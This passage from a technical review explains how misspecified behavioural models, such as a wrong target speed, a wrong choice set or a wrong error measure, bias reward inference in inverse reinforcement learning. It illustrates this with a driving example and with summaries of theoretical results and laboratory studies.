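The product of speed error and acceleration, summed over such a recording, equals half the change in the squared speed error from start to end, because everything in between cancels. With only the speed and acceleration terms, C can therefore be positive only if the recording ends closer to the target speed than it began. A driver who starts and ends at 23 and firmly corrects every departure will get a C near zero, even with 23 as the target in the formula.

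A small C therefore does not prove that the target is wrong. The Purdue simulator saved 60 samples a second, and some of the students will have left a tyre at a speed farther from 20 m/s than their approach speed. Depending on how closely spaced the fitted moments were, this could explain some of the zeros that Jensen and colleagues found, although their cost function has three more terms.

### Predictions from other starting speeds

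A fitted cost function with the wrong target speed can still predict well at the speeds in the recording. The table compares the driver who prefers 23 with the model fitted to that driver's cruising (gain 0.035, target 20). It shows how the average speed of each changes over ten seconds, again without limits on acceleration.

| Starting speed (m/s) | Driver after 10 s | Fitted model after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
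| 16 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| 23 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| 26 | 23.1 | 24.2 |

When a driver starts at 23 m/s, the model's predicted speed is off by less than 1 m/s after ten seconds, because the predicted and actual changes are both small. When a driver starts at 20 m/s, the model predicts no change on average, but the real driver speeds up and after ten seconds is about 22 metres ahead of the predicted position. The error is largest for a driver who has slowed to 16 m/s, perhaps for a bend.

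The fit to the driver who was speeding up has C = 0, so it predicts that, on average, every car will keep its current speed. The fit to the driver who joined the road slowly has the opposite error. If that driver later cruises at 23 m/s, the model predicts braking at 2.3 m/s², enough to bring the car most of the way down to 20 m/s within three seconds. An automated car relying on this prediction might move into a gap that the human driver would not open.

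Morales and Ferreri had a related problem with their small single-seat vehicles. The people they recorded were almost always at cruising speed, but the planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. They point out that a fit without low-speed data leaves standing still "unpriced", meaning that nothing in the data determines how bad it is. A wrong target speed makes this worse, because the cost function then assigns definite but false costs to speeds where it has no data.

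Testing a model on new people may not reveal such an error. Morales and Ferreri refitted their model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and scoring the model on that pair's choices. This is a good test of whether the weights carry over to other people. But if the drivers left out also spend nearly all their time at cruising speed, the test contains few of the situations where a wrong target would matter most.

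### How the error spreads to other weights

Most driving models have features besides speed and acceleration, and some of these can account for speed changes that a wrong target leaves unexplained. For the driver who prefers 23, the average acceleration is −k·(v − 20) + 3k. The model with a target of 20 has no term for the constant 3k, which is about 1.05 m/s². Any feature that tends to be active when the driver is speeding up can account for part of it.

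Suppose half the recorded choices come from open road, where the driver averages 23 m/s, and half from just after an obstacle, where the average is 22 m/s because the driver has had to brake. The standard deviation is 1 m/s in both. The driver follows the same rule everywhere and has no special wish to accelerate after obstacles. A researcher adds a term that lets the model favour or discourage acceleration there. With a target speed of 23 m/s, the new term correctly comes out at zero. With a target of 20 m/s, the gain falls to 0.06 and the new term adds 0.48 m/s² of acceleration just after obstacles.

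The two errors cancel at 22 m/s, where the model correctly predicts an average acceleration of 0.35 m/s², but not at other speeds. If the driver passes an obstacle at 25 m/s, the model predicts gentle acceleration, while the real driver brakes at about 0.7 m/s². A researcher reading the weights might also suppose that obstacles make the driver want to hurry away. Bends could produce the same result, since drivers often slow down for them and speed up afterwards.

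How far the error can spread depends on the other features. In Jensen and colleagues' cost function, accelerating at 1 m/s² for the 1.2-second preview moves the car only 0.72 m farther along the road. That hardly changes its distance from the lane centre, and the tyre term has almost no effect more than 0.6 m from the tyre. Those two terms can therefore account for few of the speed changes, and most of the error probably went into D.

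Robot experiments show a similar spread of error to other weights when a model lacks a feature that matters to the person. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes a simulated task in which a robot feeds a patient. The reward model learns from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and in one test it had no access to the number of food particles on the spoon. It gave extra weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth, as well as to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth without keeping the food on it. The extra weight on distance is weaker evidence that the missing feature caused the error, because a similar weight appeared when the model had access to every relevant feature.

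A motive that the model leaves out can also look like noise. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration that keeps a cup away from a person's body, which none of the three features in the robot's model can express. The method estimates the noise level along with the weights. For this demonstration, it assigns about equal plausibility to nearly all combinations of weights and estimates a high noise level.

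The driver who holds 23 m/s shows both effects. The rise in D from 1 to 1.20 is a false weight, and the fall in S from 1.72 to 1.25 makes the driver look more erratic. Morales and Ferreri guarded against this kind of spread. They calculated how each driver's options related to the other vehicle using the path it actually took instead of a predicted one, so that prediction errors would not end up in the driver's weights.

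## Theorems and simulations on reward inference from a wrong model

Fitting the formula with 20 m/s to the driver who prefers 23 m/s gives a C of about 0.036 instead of the true 0.5, no matter how long the recording is. Statisticians have studied this behaviour of maximum likelihood for decades, and several papers since 2020 have covered how badly it can mislead IRL.

### Where a fit under a wrong model settles

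The theory relies on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g is the distribution that produced the data and f is the model's distribution, then

KL(g, f) = average of [log g(x) − log f(x)], over data x drawn from g

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Lecture notes from Stanford show that the parameters with the lowest divergence are also those with the highest average log-likelihood, because the average of log g(x) does not depend on the model's parameters. With enough data, maximum likelihood estimates approach these parameters whether or not the model is right.

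A correct model reaches zero divergence at the true parameters, but fitting a wrong model finds the closest distribution available, whose parameters may be far from the true ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that the estimate still converges to a definite limit, but that this limit may be wrong for the parameters of interest and the standard significance tests are invalid. A researcher with hours of driving data could therefore get a very precise estimate of C that is wrong by a factor of fourteen.

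The speed example shows why the fit abandons the true weights. Suppose the researcher enters the true values, C = 0.5 and D = 1, but leaves the target at 20. At every speed, the model's average acceleration is then off by kΔ, where k is the driver's gain and Δ is the gap between the preferred speed and the target. The model and the driver both have bell curves with variance 1/(2S), and for two such curves the divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance:

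KL = (kΔ)² / (2 × 1/(2S)) = k²Δ²S

With Δ = 3, this divergence is about 1.88 nats (natural-log units), so the driver's actual choices are typically about 6.6 times as probable under the driver's own rule as under the model. At the fitted weights, the divergence is only 0.16 nats, a factor of about 1.2, so a model with the wrong target describes the driving much better with false weights than with the true ones.

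### How much a small error in the model can matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour guarantees a small error in the inferred reward parameters. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the rule a person actually uses to turn reward parameters into actions and the rule the learner assumes.

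Their first theorem concerns problems with continuous actions, such as choosing an acceleration. For any recording and any assumed model, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every state but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, so the error does not come from unlucky sampling.

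The construction gives the person a bias towards the exact actions in the recording. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person really prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the learner concludes that the person likes high numbers. The interval is so narrow that the bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. A driver with such a bias would be strongly drawn to an acceleration of exactly 0.400 m/s² and indifferent to 0.401. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and they are surely right.

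Their second theorem excludes these cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c > 0 in every direction. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits, calculated at the true parameters. With unlimited data, the fit moves away from the true parameters only because doing so lowers the divergence. Since the divergence cannot fall below zero, the move can gain at most the divergence at the true parameters. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d to the peak must gain at least (c/2)·d². Therefore (c/2)·d² cannot exceed the divergence at the true parameters, which is the bound.

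Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The condition fails in their simple example of a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

### The bound applied to a wrong target speed

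The condition also fails in the speed example. At exactly 20 m/s, the cost of an acceleration u is C·(1.2u)² + D·u² = (1.44C + D)·u². Raising C by 0.1 and lowering D by 0.144 leaves every probability unchanged, so the log-likelihood has zero curvature in that direction. Jensen and colleagues' proof that the log-likelihood is concave does not rule this out, because a concave function can have flat directions.

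The argument for the bound still works if the log-likelihood has enough curvature on average over the recording. For the invented driver, whose speeds have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the smallest average curvature between the true and fitted weights is 0.32 to 0.34, depending on the gap. The table uses these values and gives the error as the straight-line distance between the true weights (0.5 and 1) and the fitted weights.

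| Gap between preferred speed and target (m/s) | KL divergence (nats) | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 3.34 | 0.50 |

The bound is useful only for drivers who comply almost perfectly. At a gap of 3 m/s, it allows errors several times larger than the weights, and even at 0.5 m/s it does not exclude a C of zero. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the driver's preferred speed would have to be within about 0.09 m/s of the instructed one, a smaller difference than most people could read on a speedometer.

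The actual errors are smaller than the bound, partly because c reflects the direction in which the likelihood is flattest. That direction is close to D, but most of the error is in C.

The theorem also leaves out the target speed, because it concerns only the distance between two sets of weights. If a fit returned exactly C = 0.5 and D = 1 with 20 in the formula, that distance would be zero, but the cost function would still describe a driver who wants to travel at 20 m/s.

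### Simulated biases and ten human players

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between the two kinds of error in simulations. The first set used small grids in which an agent can head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. Lava lies along the way, and the agent slips in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. The learner infers how much the goal is worth, assuming that the demonstrator is noisy but otherwise rational. One demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping, and so headed for the goal too readily. Another gave too little weight to the future and preferred the waypoint.

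In all three grid layouts, a small divergence between the real and assumed behaviour went with a small error in the inferred reward. These results are better than the theory guarantees. Hong and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's false beliefs about slipping increase the divergence by at most a constant times the error in those beliefs. But that constant is 75,000 for the grid's five actions, a goal reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice. The evidence that these biases do limited harm therefore comes from the simulations.

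The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how a simulated pilot flew the craft. Some pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The errors were again small when the assumed model was close to the pilot's real behaviour.

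For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes competent flying would place the pad too close to the crash site. Hong and colleagues then mixed increasing proportions of the imitation policy into the assumed model. As the model came closer to the players' behavior, the inferred pad position became steadily more accurate, and a nearly correct model never produced a terrible estimate.

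This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing in the imitation policy improves the model in exactly the right direction, whereas a researcher who refines a model by guesswork may fix one error and introduce another. The data also came from the imitation policy, which had already averaged out any differences between the ten players. And the players were presumably all trying to land on the pad, even though they were bad at it, which is a different problem from drivers who can hold 45 mph but choose another speed.

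### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors in a behavioural model still allow an acceptable reward to be inferred. They use two standards for acceptability. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

The Boltzmann model is robust, by the weaker standard, to any demonstrator who takes the best action more often than the others and gives every action some probability. By the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β, the number that sets how consistently people act on their preferences. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error by either standard. None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how actions change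 the world.

These standards don't distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. To compute this measure, called a STARC distance, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what remains to the same length, and halve the distance between the results. The measure ranges from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. A value of 0.5 means that the scaled rewards, as vectors, are 60 degrees apart.

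Under this measure, an error in the Boltzmann model is harmless only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model would for some reward close to the true one. The definition of robustness also requires that the model can always reproduce the demonstrator's behavior with some reward in the class. The driver who holds 23 m/s violates this second requirement, because no values of C and D with a target of 20 reproduce that driver's choices. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about such a fit.

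Skalse and Abate's main finding is that very small errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, no limit on the difference in behaviour, however strict, guarantees an inferred reward that is even roughly right. Weak preferences are a simple example. A driver with C = 0.001 very slightly prefers speeds near 20, while a driver with C = −0.001 very slightly avoids them. Their accelerations are almost indistinguishable, so a minute error in the behavioural model could make the inferred preference the opposite of the true one.

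A discount factor that is wrong by any amount can also lead to an error of 0.5 or more. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state, does not change the behaviour of someone who discounts by γ. If the learner assumes a slightly different factor, the two terms no longer cancel completely. The remainder is Φ times the difference between the two factors, which can outweigh everything else in the reward if Φ is large enough.

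### Why the two sets of results point in different directions

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about imperfect models and Skalse and Abate are pessimistic, but their theorems are compatible because they address different questions. Hong and colleagues' bound applies to one true reward and averages over the states the demonstrator visits. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which excludes cases in which the data provide little information about the parameters. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in the class, including those so weak that they hardly affect behaviour.

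The two analyses also measure errors in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, which makes C = 0.001 and C = −0.001 nearly identical, while the STARC distance would treat them as opposites. Multiplying every weight by ten is a large error under squared distance but no error under STARC, because it does not change which policies are better. Squared distance also depends on the units, because the weights do.

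Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for these reasons. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have, and that the paper does not show whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The speed example supports the last objection, since strong log-concavity fails there even though the driving model is very simple.

The pessimistic results also have limits. Skalse and Abate's proof about discount factors requires a reward class rich enough to contain the function Φ, and they acknowledge that a narrower class may exclude it. Jensen and colleagues' cost function has only five weights and no discount factor, so it avoids this problem. But a narrow class helps only if it contains the true reward. Both Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate assume that it does, and their main results are about wrong behavioural models.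 If the driver does not want the instructed speed, the error is in the reward class, and a better model of human irrationality would not remove it.

### Options that the demonstrator did not consider

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

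Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grids with lava and a goal. They varied which routes the simulated person could choose from and which ones the robot thought were available. They measured the harm as regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every version of the error, so the errors often did no harm.

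The averages varied much more. When the person could take the best route and the robot only imagined some extra, worse ones, the error helped slightly, with a mean regret of −0.04. When the best route was missing from the person's options and the robot's list included all of those options plus others, mean regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the best route was missing and the robot also overlooked some of the person's actual options. The person's choice can then be the worst of all the options the robot knows about, which leads the robot to conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they do want, for instance as much lava as possible.

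Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, since this makes the worst situation less likely, but a further simulation shows an exception. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Although the robot was wrong about only this one route, it inferred the reward very poorly, with a regret of 0.67.

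An instruction can narrow a person's options in the same way. A volunteer told to hold 45 mph may never consider stopping, or slowing to 20 mph through a bend. If the model counts these as options the volunteer rejected, the volunteer's fitted reward will include a dislike of slow driving that may come entirely from the instruction.

### Objectives outside the reward class

The unwanted target speed is more like the case of the pushed robot arm, whose reward class could not represent distance from the person's body. For such cases, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and learn less from the person when the explanation is poor. They demonstrated the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. When a person pushed the arm for a reason the robot could not represent, the poor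 fit served as a warning. A driving model could treat a fall in S, the tightness of the driver's choices, as a similar warning. But an erratic driver who really does prefer 20 m/s would also have a low S.

With a large enough reward class, a wrong model can fit the demonstrations exactly, so a poor fit no longer reveals the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a short proof that a maximum-entropy model, a many-step version of the Boltzmann model, can explain any behaviour that gives every action some probability. The proof sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The exponentials of these rewards then add up to one in every state, which makes the value of every future state zero, so the model's choices match the person's exactly.

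A researcher with a fully flexible reward can thus fit a driver who wants 23 m/s, a driver who wants 20 but has a faulty speedometer, and a driver who is not pursuing anything, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the person has the inferred reward. The same paper notes that when people do not follow the assumed decision rule, the reward is still well defined but may not be the one they have. If the researcher fixes the target at 20, the model at least fits visibly worse when the driver wants something else.

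In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who is slightly wrong about the task and pursues a reward close to the correct one. They prove that a policy based on the inferred reward falls short of the best possible one by the usual sampling error plus a term proportional to the expert's shortfall. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the second term.

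The theorem applies only if the expert's objective is very close to the correct one. In a task with twenty steps, features no larger than 1 and a standard noise level, the expert's weights may differ from the correct ones by at most 1/420. The reward class must also contain the expert's mistaken objective. With separate features for speed and squared speed, the class would include a preference for 23 m/s, but a gap of 3 m/s would be far too large for the theorem.

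Villin and colleagues treat the task's objective as the truth and the expert's objective as a mistake. This makes sense for a robotics company that wants a machine to do the task properly. But a researcher who wants to know what drivers prefer needs to recover the expert's own objective. In Villin and colleagues' setting, the data come from a reward inside the class, so the fit converges to the expert's objective without bias.

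Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give a less favourable result for groups of imperfect demonstrators. They construct datasets in which the demonstrators' combined behaviour is arbitrarily close to optimal, but the error of a maximum-entropy fit never falls below a fixed size. They attribute this to maximum likelihood, which tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a shared bad habit.

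Their alternative needs no behavioural model. The researcher sets a limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible performance, then keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. If the limits are correct, the true reward is always among those kept. For drivers told to hold 45 mph, however, the researcher would have to know in advance how far each driver falls short of their own objective, which is hard to judge when that objective is unknown.

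### Preferences and errors that produce the same behaviour

All of these methods rely on an outside assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is impossible to learn this from the data as well. They represent a person as a pair of a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that behaviour never determines the pair uniquely, even if one observes the person in every possible environment.

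For the driver who settles at 23 m/s, at least three pairs fit equally well:

- The driver prefers 23 and pursues it competently.
- The driver prefers 20 but consistently ends up 3 m/s too fast, perhaps because of a misread speedometer.
- The driver hates 23 more than any other speed and consistently chooses what they like least.

Nobody would believe the third account, but it predicts the same accelerations as the first.

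Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest pair of reward and planner also fails, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as the true one. Reversing both the reward and the planner, for example, adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A robot that acted on one of these pairs could do great harm by the person's own standards. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

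One objection to Mindermann and Armstrong's argument is that it would also rule out inference in physics, where a preference for simple theories seems to work well. Physicists also have to divide what they observe into laws of nature and starting conditions, and there are countless absurd ways to do so. A defender of the argument can answer that the simplest account of human behaviour may be about neurons and contain no reward at all, in which case there is little reason to expect the simplest reward–planner pair to be the right one.

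A more practical reply is to accept that assumptions are necessary and ask how strong they have to be. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across many similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite work by Chan and colleagues showing that a learner that knows which kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

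If we assume that drivers know roughly how fast they are going and generally try to get what they want, only the first of the three accounts of the driver at 23 m/s is left. Most researchers would accept both assumptions for an experienced motorist on a familiar road. The assumption about speed is more doubtful for the six students in the Purdue simulator, who may rarely have checked how fast they were going.

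## Laboratory experiments that fit participants' own goals instead of the instructed one

Laboratory researchers can test assumptions like these more easily than someone who has only a recording of a drive, because they control what participants see and can measure parts of their behaviour separately. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, studied a task similar to holding an instructed speed. Participants had to keep a mouse cursor on a blurred spot that wandered across a screen. Moving the hand takes effort, so a participant may leave the cursor further from the spot than instructed.

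The recordings came from an earlier experiment by Bonnen and colleagues that measured how precisely three people could see the spot's position. Psychologists usually measure this with a forced-choice task, in which people see two brief displays and choose between two answers about position, hundreds of times. Tracking takes far less time. The same three people did both tasks with the same spots, which came in six widths to vary how hard they were to see against a noisy background. Researchers can therefore check anything they infer from the tracking against the forced-choice results.

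### Four models of the same movements

Bonnen and colleagues analysed the tracking with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy observations. On each frame, the filter updates its estimate of the spot's position:

new estimate = old estimate + K·(observed position − old estimate)

K lies between 0 and 1. The best K is low when the observations are noisy, because a surprising observation is more likely to be an error than a real movement. In this first model, the cursor's position stands for the person's estimate, and the only unknown is the perceptual uncertainty, the standard deviation of the error in what the person sees. The model has no penalty for moving, so poor vision is its only possible explanation for a lagging cursor.

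Suppose someone sees the spot perfectly but, to save effort, closes only a fifth of the gap on each frame. If a researcher fits the filter to a long recording of this person by maximum likelihood, the best K is 0.36. That K corresponds to a perceptual uncertainty of about 2.2 times the spot's typical step, so the researcher would wrongly infer that the person has rather poor vision.

Straub and Rothkopf's second model, the optimal actor, adds two things to uncertainty about the spot's position: the person is also uncertain about the cursor's position, and the hand does not move exactly as intended. The cost function is the one the researcher had in mind, the squared distance between cursor and spot, so the best policy is to move the cursor all the way to where the spot seems to be.

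The third model, the bounded actor, also pays for movement:

cost = (distance to the spot)² + c·(size of the movement)²

In a simple version of this model with c = 20, the best policy is to close exactly a fifth of the gap on each frame. The person in the example would then be optimally pursuing their own objective rather than the instructed one.

The fourth model, the subjective actor, also allows for participants being wrong about how the spot moves. The spot actually moved in a random walk, with each step independent of the last. A participant might believe that its velocity carries over from one frame to the next, and so overshoot when it changes direction.

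Each model contains the previous one as a special case. If effort did not matter to a participant, the estimate of c would be close to zero, and the bounded actor would become the optimal actor. Straub and Rothkopf's method can reject the instructed cost because that cost is one option within a larger class, whereas Jensen and colleagues' cost function allowed only one target speed. However, all the actor models still assume that the participant wants the cursor on the spot, so none of them could represent someone who prefers to keep it slightly to one side.

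### Working back from the cursor to the person

The researcher knows where the spot and the cursor were, but not what the participant saw or believed. For each candidate set of parameters, Straub and Rothkopf first work out how a person with those parameters would best estimate the spot's position and move the cursor. They then go through the recording frame by frame, using a bell curve to represent where the participant might think the spot is.

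At each frame, this bell curve predicts the next positions on the screen. The probability of the recorded positions under that prediction is the frame's contribution to the likelihood. The recorded movement then updates the bell curve. If the cursor swings left, for example, the participant probably thinks the spot is on the left. Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood of the whole recording, and combining that with prior distributions gives a range of plausible values for every parameter. In the subjective actor, the participant's policy comes from how they believe the spot moves, while the spot follows its true motion.

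Straub and Rothkopf tested the method on simulated participants whose parameters they knew. With two minutes of tracking, the 95% interval for perceptual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. For comparison, they cite simulations of a standard forced-choice task in which 800 trials, or about twenty minutes, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6.

They then simulated participants with different effort costs and unsteady hands, and fitted all four models to each. The two models with an effort cost estimated perceptual uncertainty close to its true value. The other two overestimated it, and the Kalman filter, which also leaves out the unsteadiness of the hand, was the least accurate. The invented driver's D rose for the same reason when the target speed was wrong. But the four models covered all the motives of the simulated participants, so the simulations do not show how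 the method performs when a participant has a motive that none of the models includes.

### The three real participants

For the recordings, Straub and Rothkopf estimated perceptual uncertainty separately for each spot width and assumed effort cost and unsteadiness stayed the same throughout. The table compares the simplest and the most general model. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tracking and forced-choice tasks give the same estimate.

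| Measure | Kalman filter | Subjective actor |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual uncertainty relative to the benchmark, five higher contrasts | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| The same, lowest contrast | 5.87 | 4.40 |
| Correlation between simulated and real movement patterns | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The movement patterns in the last row show how strongly the cursor's velocity follows the spot's velocity at different delays. A formal comparison of the four models, which accounts for the greater flexibility of the more general ones, also favoured the subjective actor. Its Akaike weight, a measure of relative support that adds up to one across the models, exceeded 0.98 for each participant. Straub and Rothkopf treated the noise in each of the sixty frames a second as independent. They note that this may exaggerate the differences between models, but see no reason why it should favour any one of them.

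The ratios in the table are twice as large as those first published. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explain in *Correction* that their code multiplied the forced-choice results by √2 when it should have divided by it. Division is needed because a forced-choice judgement compares two noisy impressions, and their difference varies √2 times as much as either one. The original ratios at the higher contrasts were 1.73 for the filter and 1.20 for the subjective actor.

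Straub and Rothkopf write that the correction did not qualitatively change their conclusions. The ranking of the models is the same, but the subjective actor removed about 43% of the filter's excess over the benchmark, down from about 73% in the original figures. Its corrected estimates are still more than double the benchmark.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the benchmark, since traditional tests of perception also often disagree with each other. The larger gap at the lowest contrast probably needs another explanation. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up tracking a spot they could still see. In that case, their objective changed with the difficulty of the task, and a single value of c for all contrasts would be wrong. Straub and Rothkopf also suggest that the visual system may combine information over longer periods when contrast is low.

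One cannot attribute the whole improvement to the effort cost, because the subjective actor also adds uncertainty about the cursor, unsteady movement and possibly false beliefs to the Kalman filter. The beliefs seem to matter, because the fits suggest that two of the three participants expected the spot to have a velocity that it did not have. The best evidence for the effort cost is that the optimal actor predicted the data worse than the bounded actor, which differs only in having that cost. But Straub and Rothkopf do not report how much of the improvement in perceptual uncertainty came from each addition.

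They found similar results in other recordings. When three people tracked a target with a finger, the subjective actor fitted two of them best, and the bounded actor, with correct beliefs, fitted the third. The subjective actor also fitted best when one person, two monkeys and a marmoset followed a moving pattern of dots with their eyes. The groups were again very small, although each participant contributed a lot of data.

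### How bad a large miss is

Even when people accept a target, they may not weigh errors as a researcher assumes. Most models of movement use squared error, in which missing by 4 cm is sixteen times as bad as missing by 1 cm. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, cite a 2004 study of aiming by Körding and Wolpert as evidence that people do not always penalise errors quadratically. According to *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards*, squared error can be a good approximation but tends to penalise large errors too heavily.

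A researcher who assumes the wrong error measure can misjudge which point someone is trying to hit. Suppose that four out of five shots land 1 cm to the left of where a person aims, and the fifth lands 4 cm to the right. The average error is zero, so someone who minimises squared error aims straight at the target. Someone who minimises the total distance from the target does better by aiming 1 cm to the right. Four shots then hit exactly and the fifth misses by 5 cm, for a total of 5 cm instead of 8. A researcher who assumes squared error will see that the shots land on average 1 cm to the right of the target, and conclude that the person is trying to hit that point.

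The speed term in Jensen and colleagues' cost function is also a squared error. Even with the right target speed, it would not fit a driver who dislikes being 2 m/s off but hardly minds whether the difference is 2 or 5 m/s.

Participants can also add a penalty that the instructions don't mention. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, the explicit goal was to finish each movement as close as possible to a target. The experimenters shifted the cursor during the movement, and participants had to correct for the shift. Participants appeared to weigh the final error against a second penalty for moving away from where the cursor would otherwise have ended up, possibly because an unplanned movement takes extra effort. Someone who minimizes both will correct only partially, even if they see the target clearly and want to reach it.

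### Where people meant to stop

The closest laboratory parallel to the driver at 23 m/s is a study that let the target vary between people. In *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression*, Huang, Harlé and colleagues (2016) asked 66 students at the University of California, San Diego, to control a virtual car with a joystick and bring it to rest at a stop sign in as little time as they could, without crossing the line. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people with depression had stopped farther away. They might have reacted more slowly, cared less about getting close, or meant to stop farther back.

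Huang and colleagues used a separate task to measure reactions. Students pushed the joystick fully forward as soon as they saw the car move. The delay before the push gave an estimate of how fast they processed what they saw, and the duration of the push gave an estimate of how fast they carried out a movement. Huang and colleagues put both estimates into their model of the driving task, which consisted of 60 trials in three blocks. In simplified form, the reward in that model was

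reward = −M·(position − G)² − (control effort)²

G is the position where the student wants to stop, and M, which Huang and colleagues call motivation, is how much the student cares about reaching it relative to the effort. G corresponds to the target speed in the driving model, and M to the speed weight C. The important difference is that they estimated G from the data instead of fixing it at the stop line.

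Students with higher scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, had intended stopping points farther from the line, and the score accounted for 27% of the variation between students. The relationship grew stronger during the session. Each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with a fitted stopping point about 0.005 units farther back in the first block and 0.013 in the third (the units are probably centimetres, on a course of 10.62 cm). The seven students with the highest scores moved their intended stopping point back by 0.36 between those blocks, while students with little or no depression moved theirs slightly closer to the line in the second block.

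Higher scores also went with slower perception and slower movement, but only weakly with lower motivation, explaining 6% of its variation. Huang and colleagues then repeated the motivation analysis without allowing for individual differences in reaction speed or intended stopping point. The share rose to 16%, and motivation differed significantly among the four groups of students, from not depressed to severely depressed. A model that cannot represent a student's own stopping point treats stopping early as low motivation, much as a fit with 20 m/s in the formula makes a driver who prefers 23 look indifferent to speed. Because Huang and colleagues removed both corrections at once, their comparison does not show how much of the change came from leaving out the stopping point alone.

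A student who was following the instruction could still have a fitted goal short of the line. Students had to avoid crossing the line, and nobody controls a joystick perfectly, so a careful student would leave some margin. Even a student with a depression score of zero had a fitted goal about 0.11 units short in the first block. The quadratic reward penalizes stopping just before and just after G equally, so it can represent this margin only by moving G back. A student with less steady control needs a larger margin to follow the same instruction.

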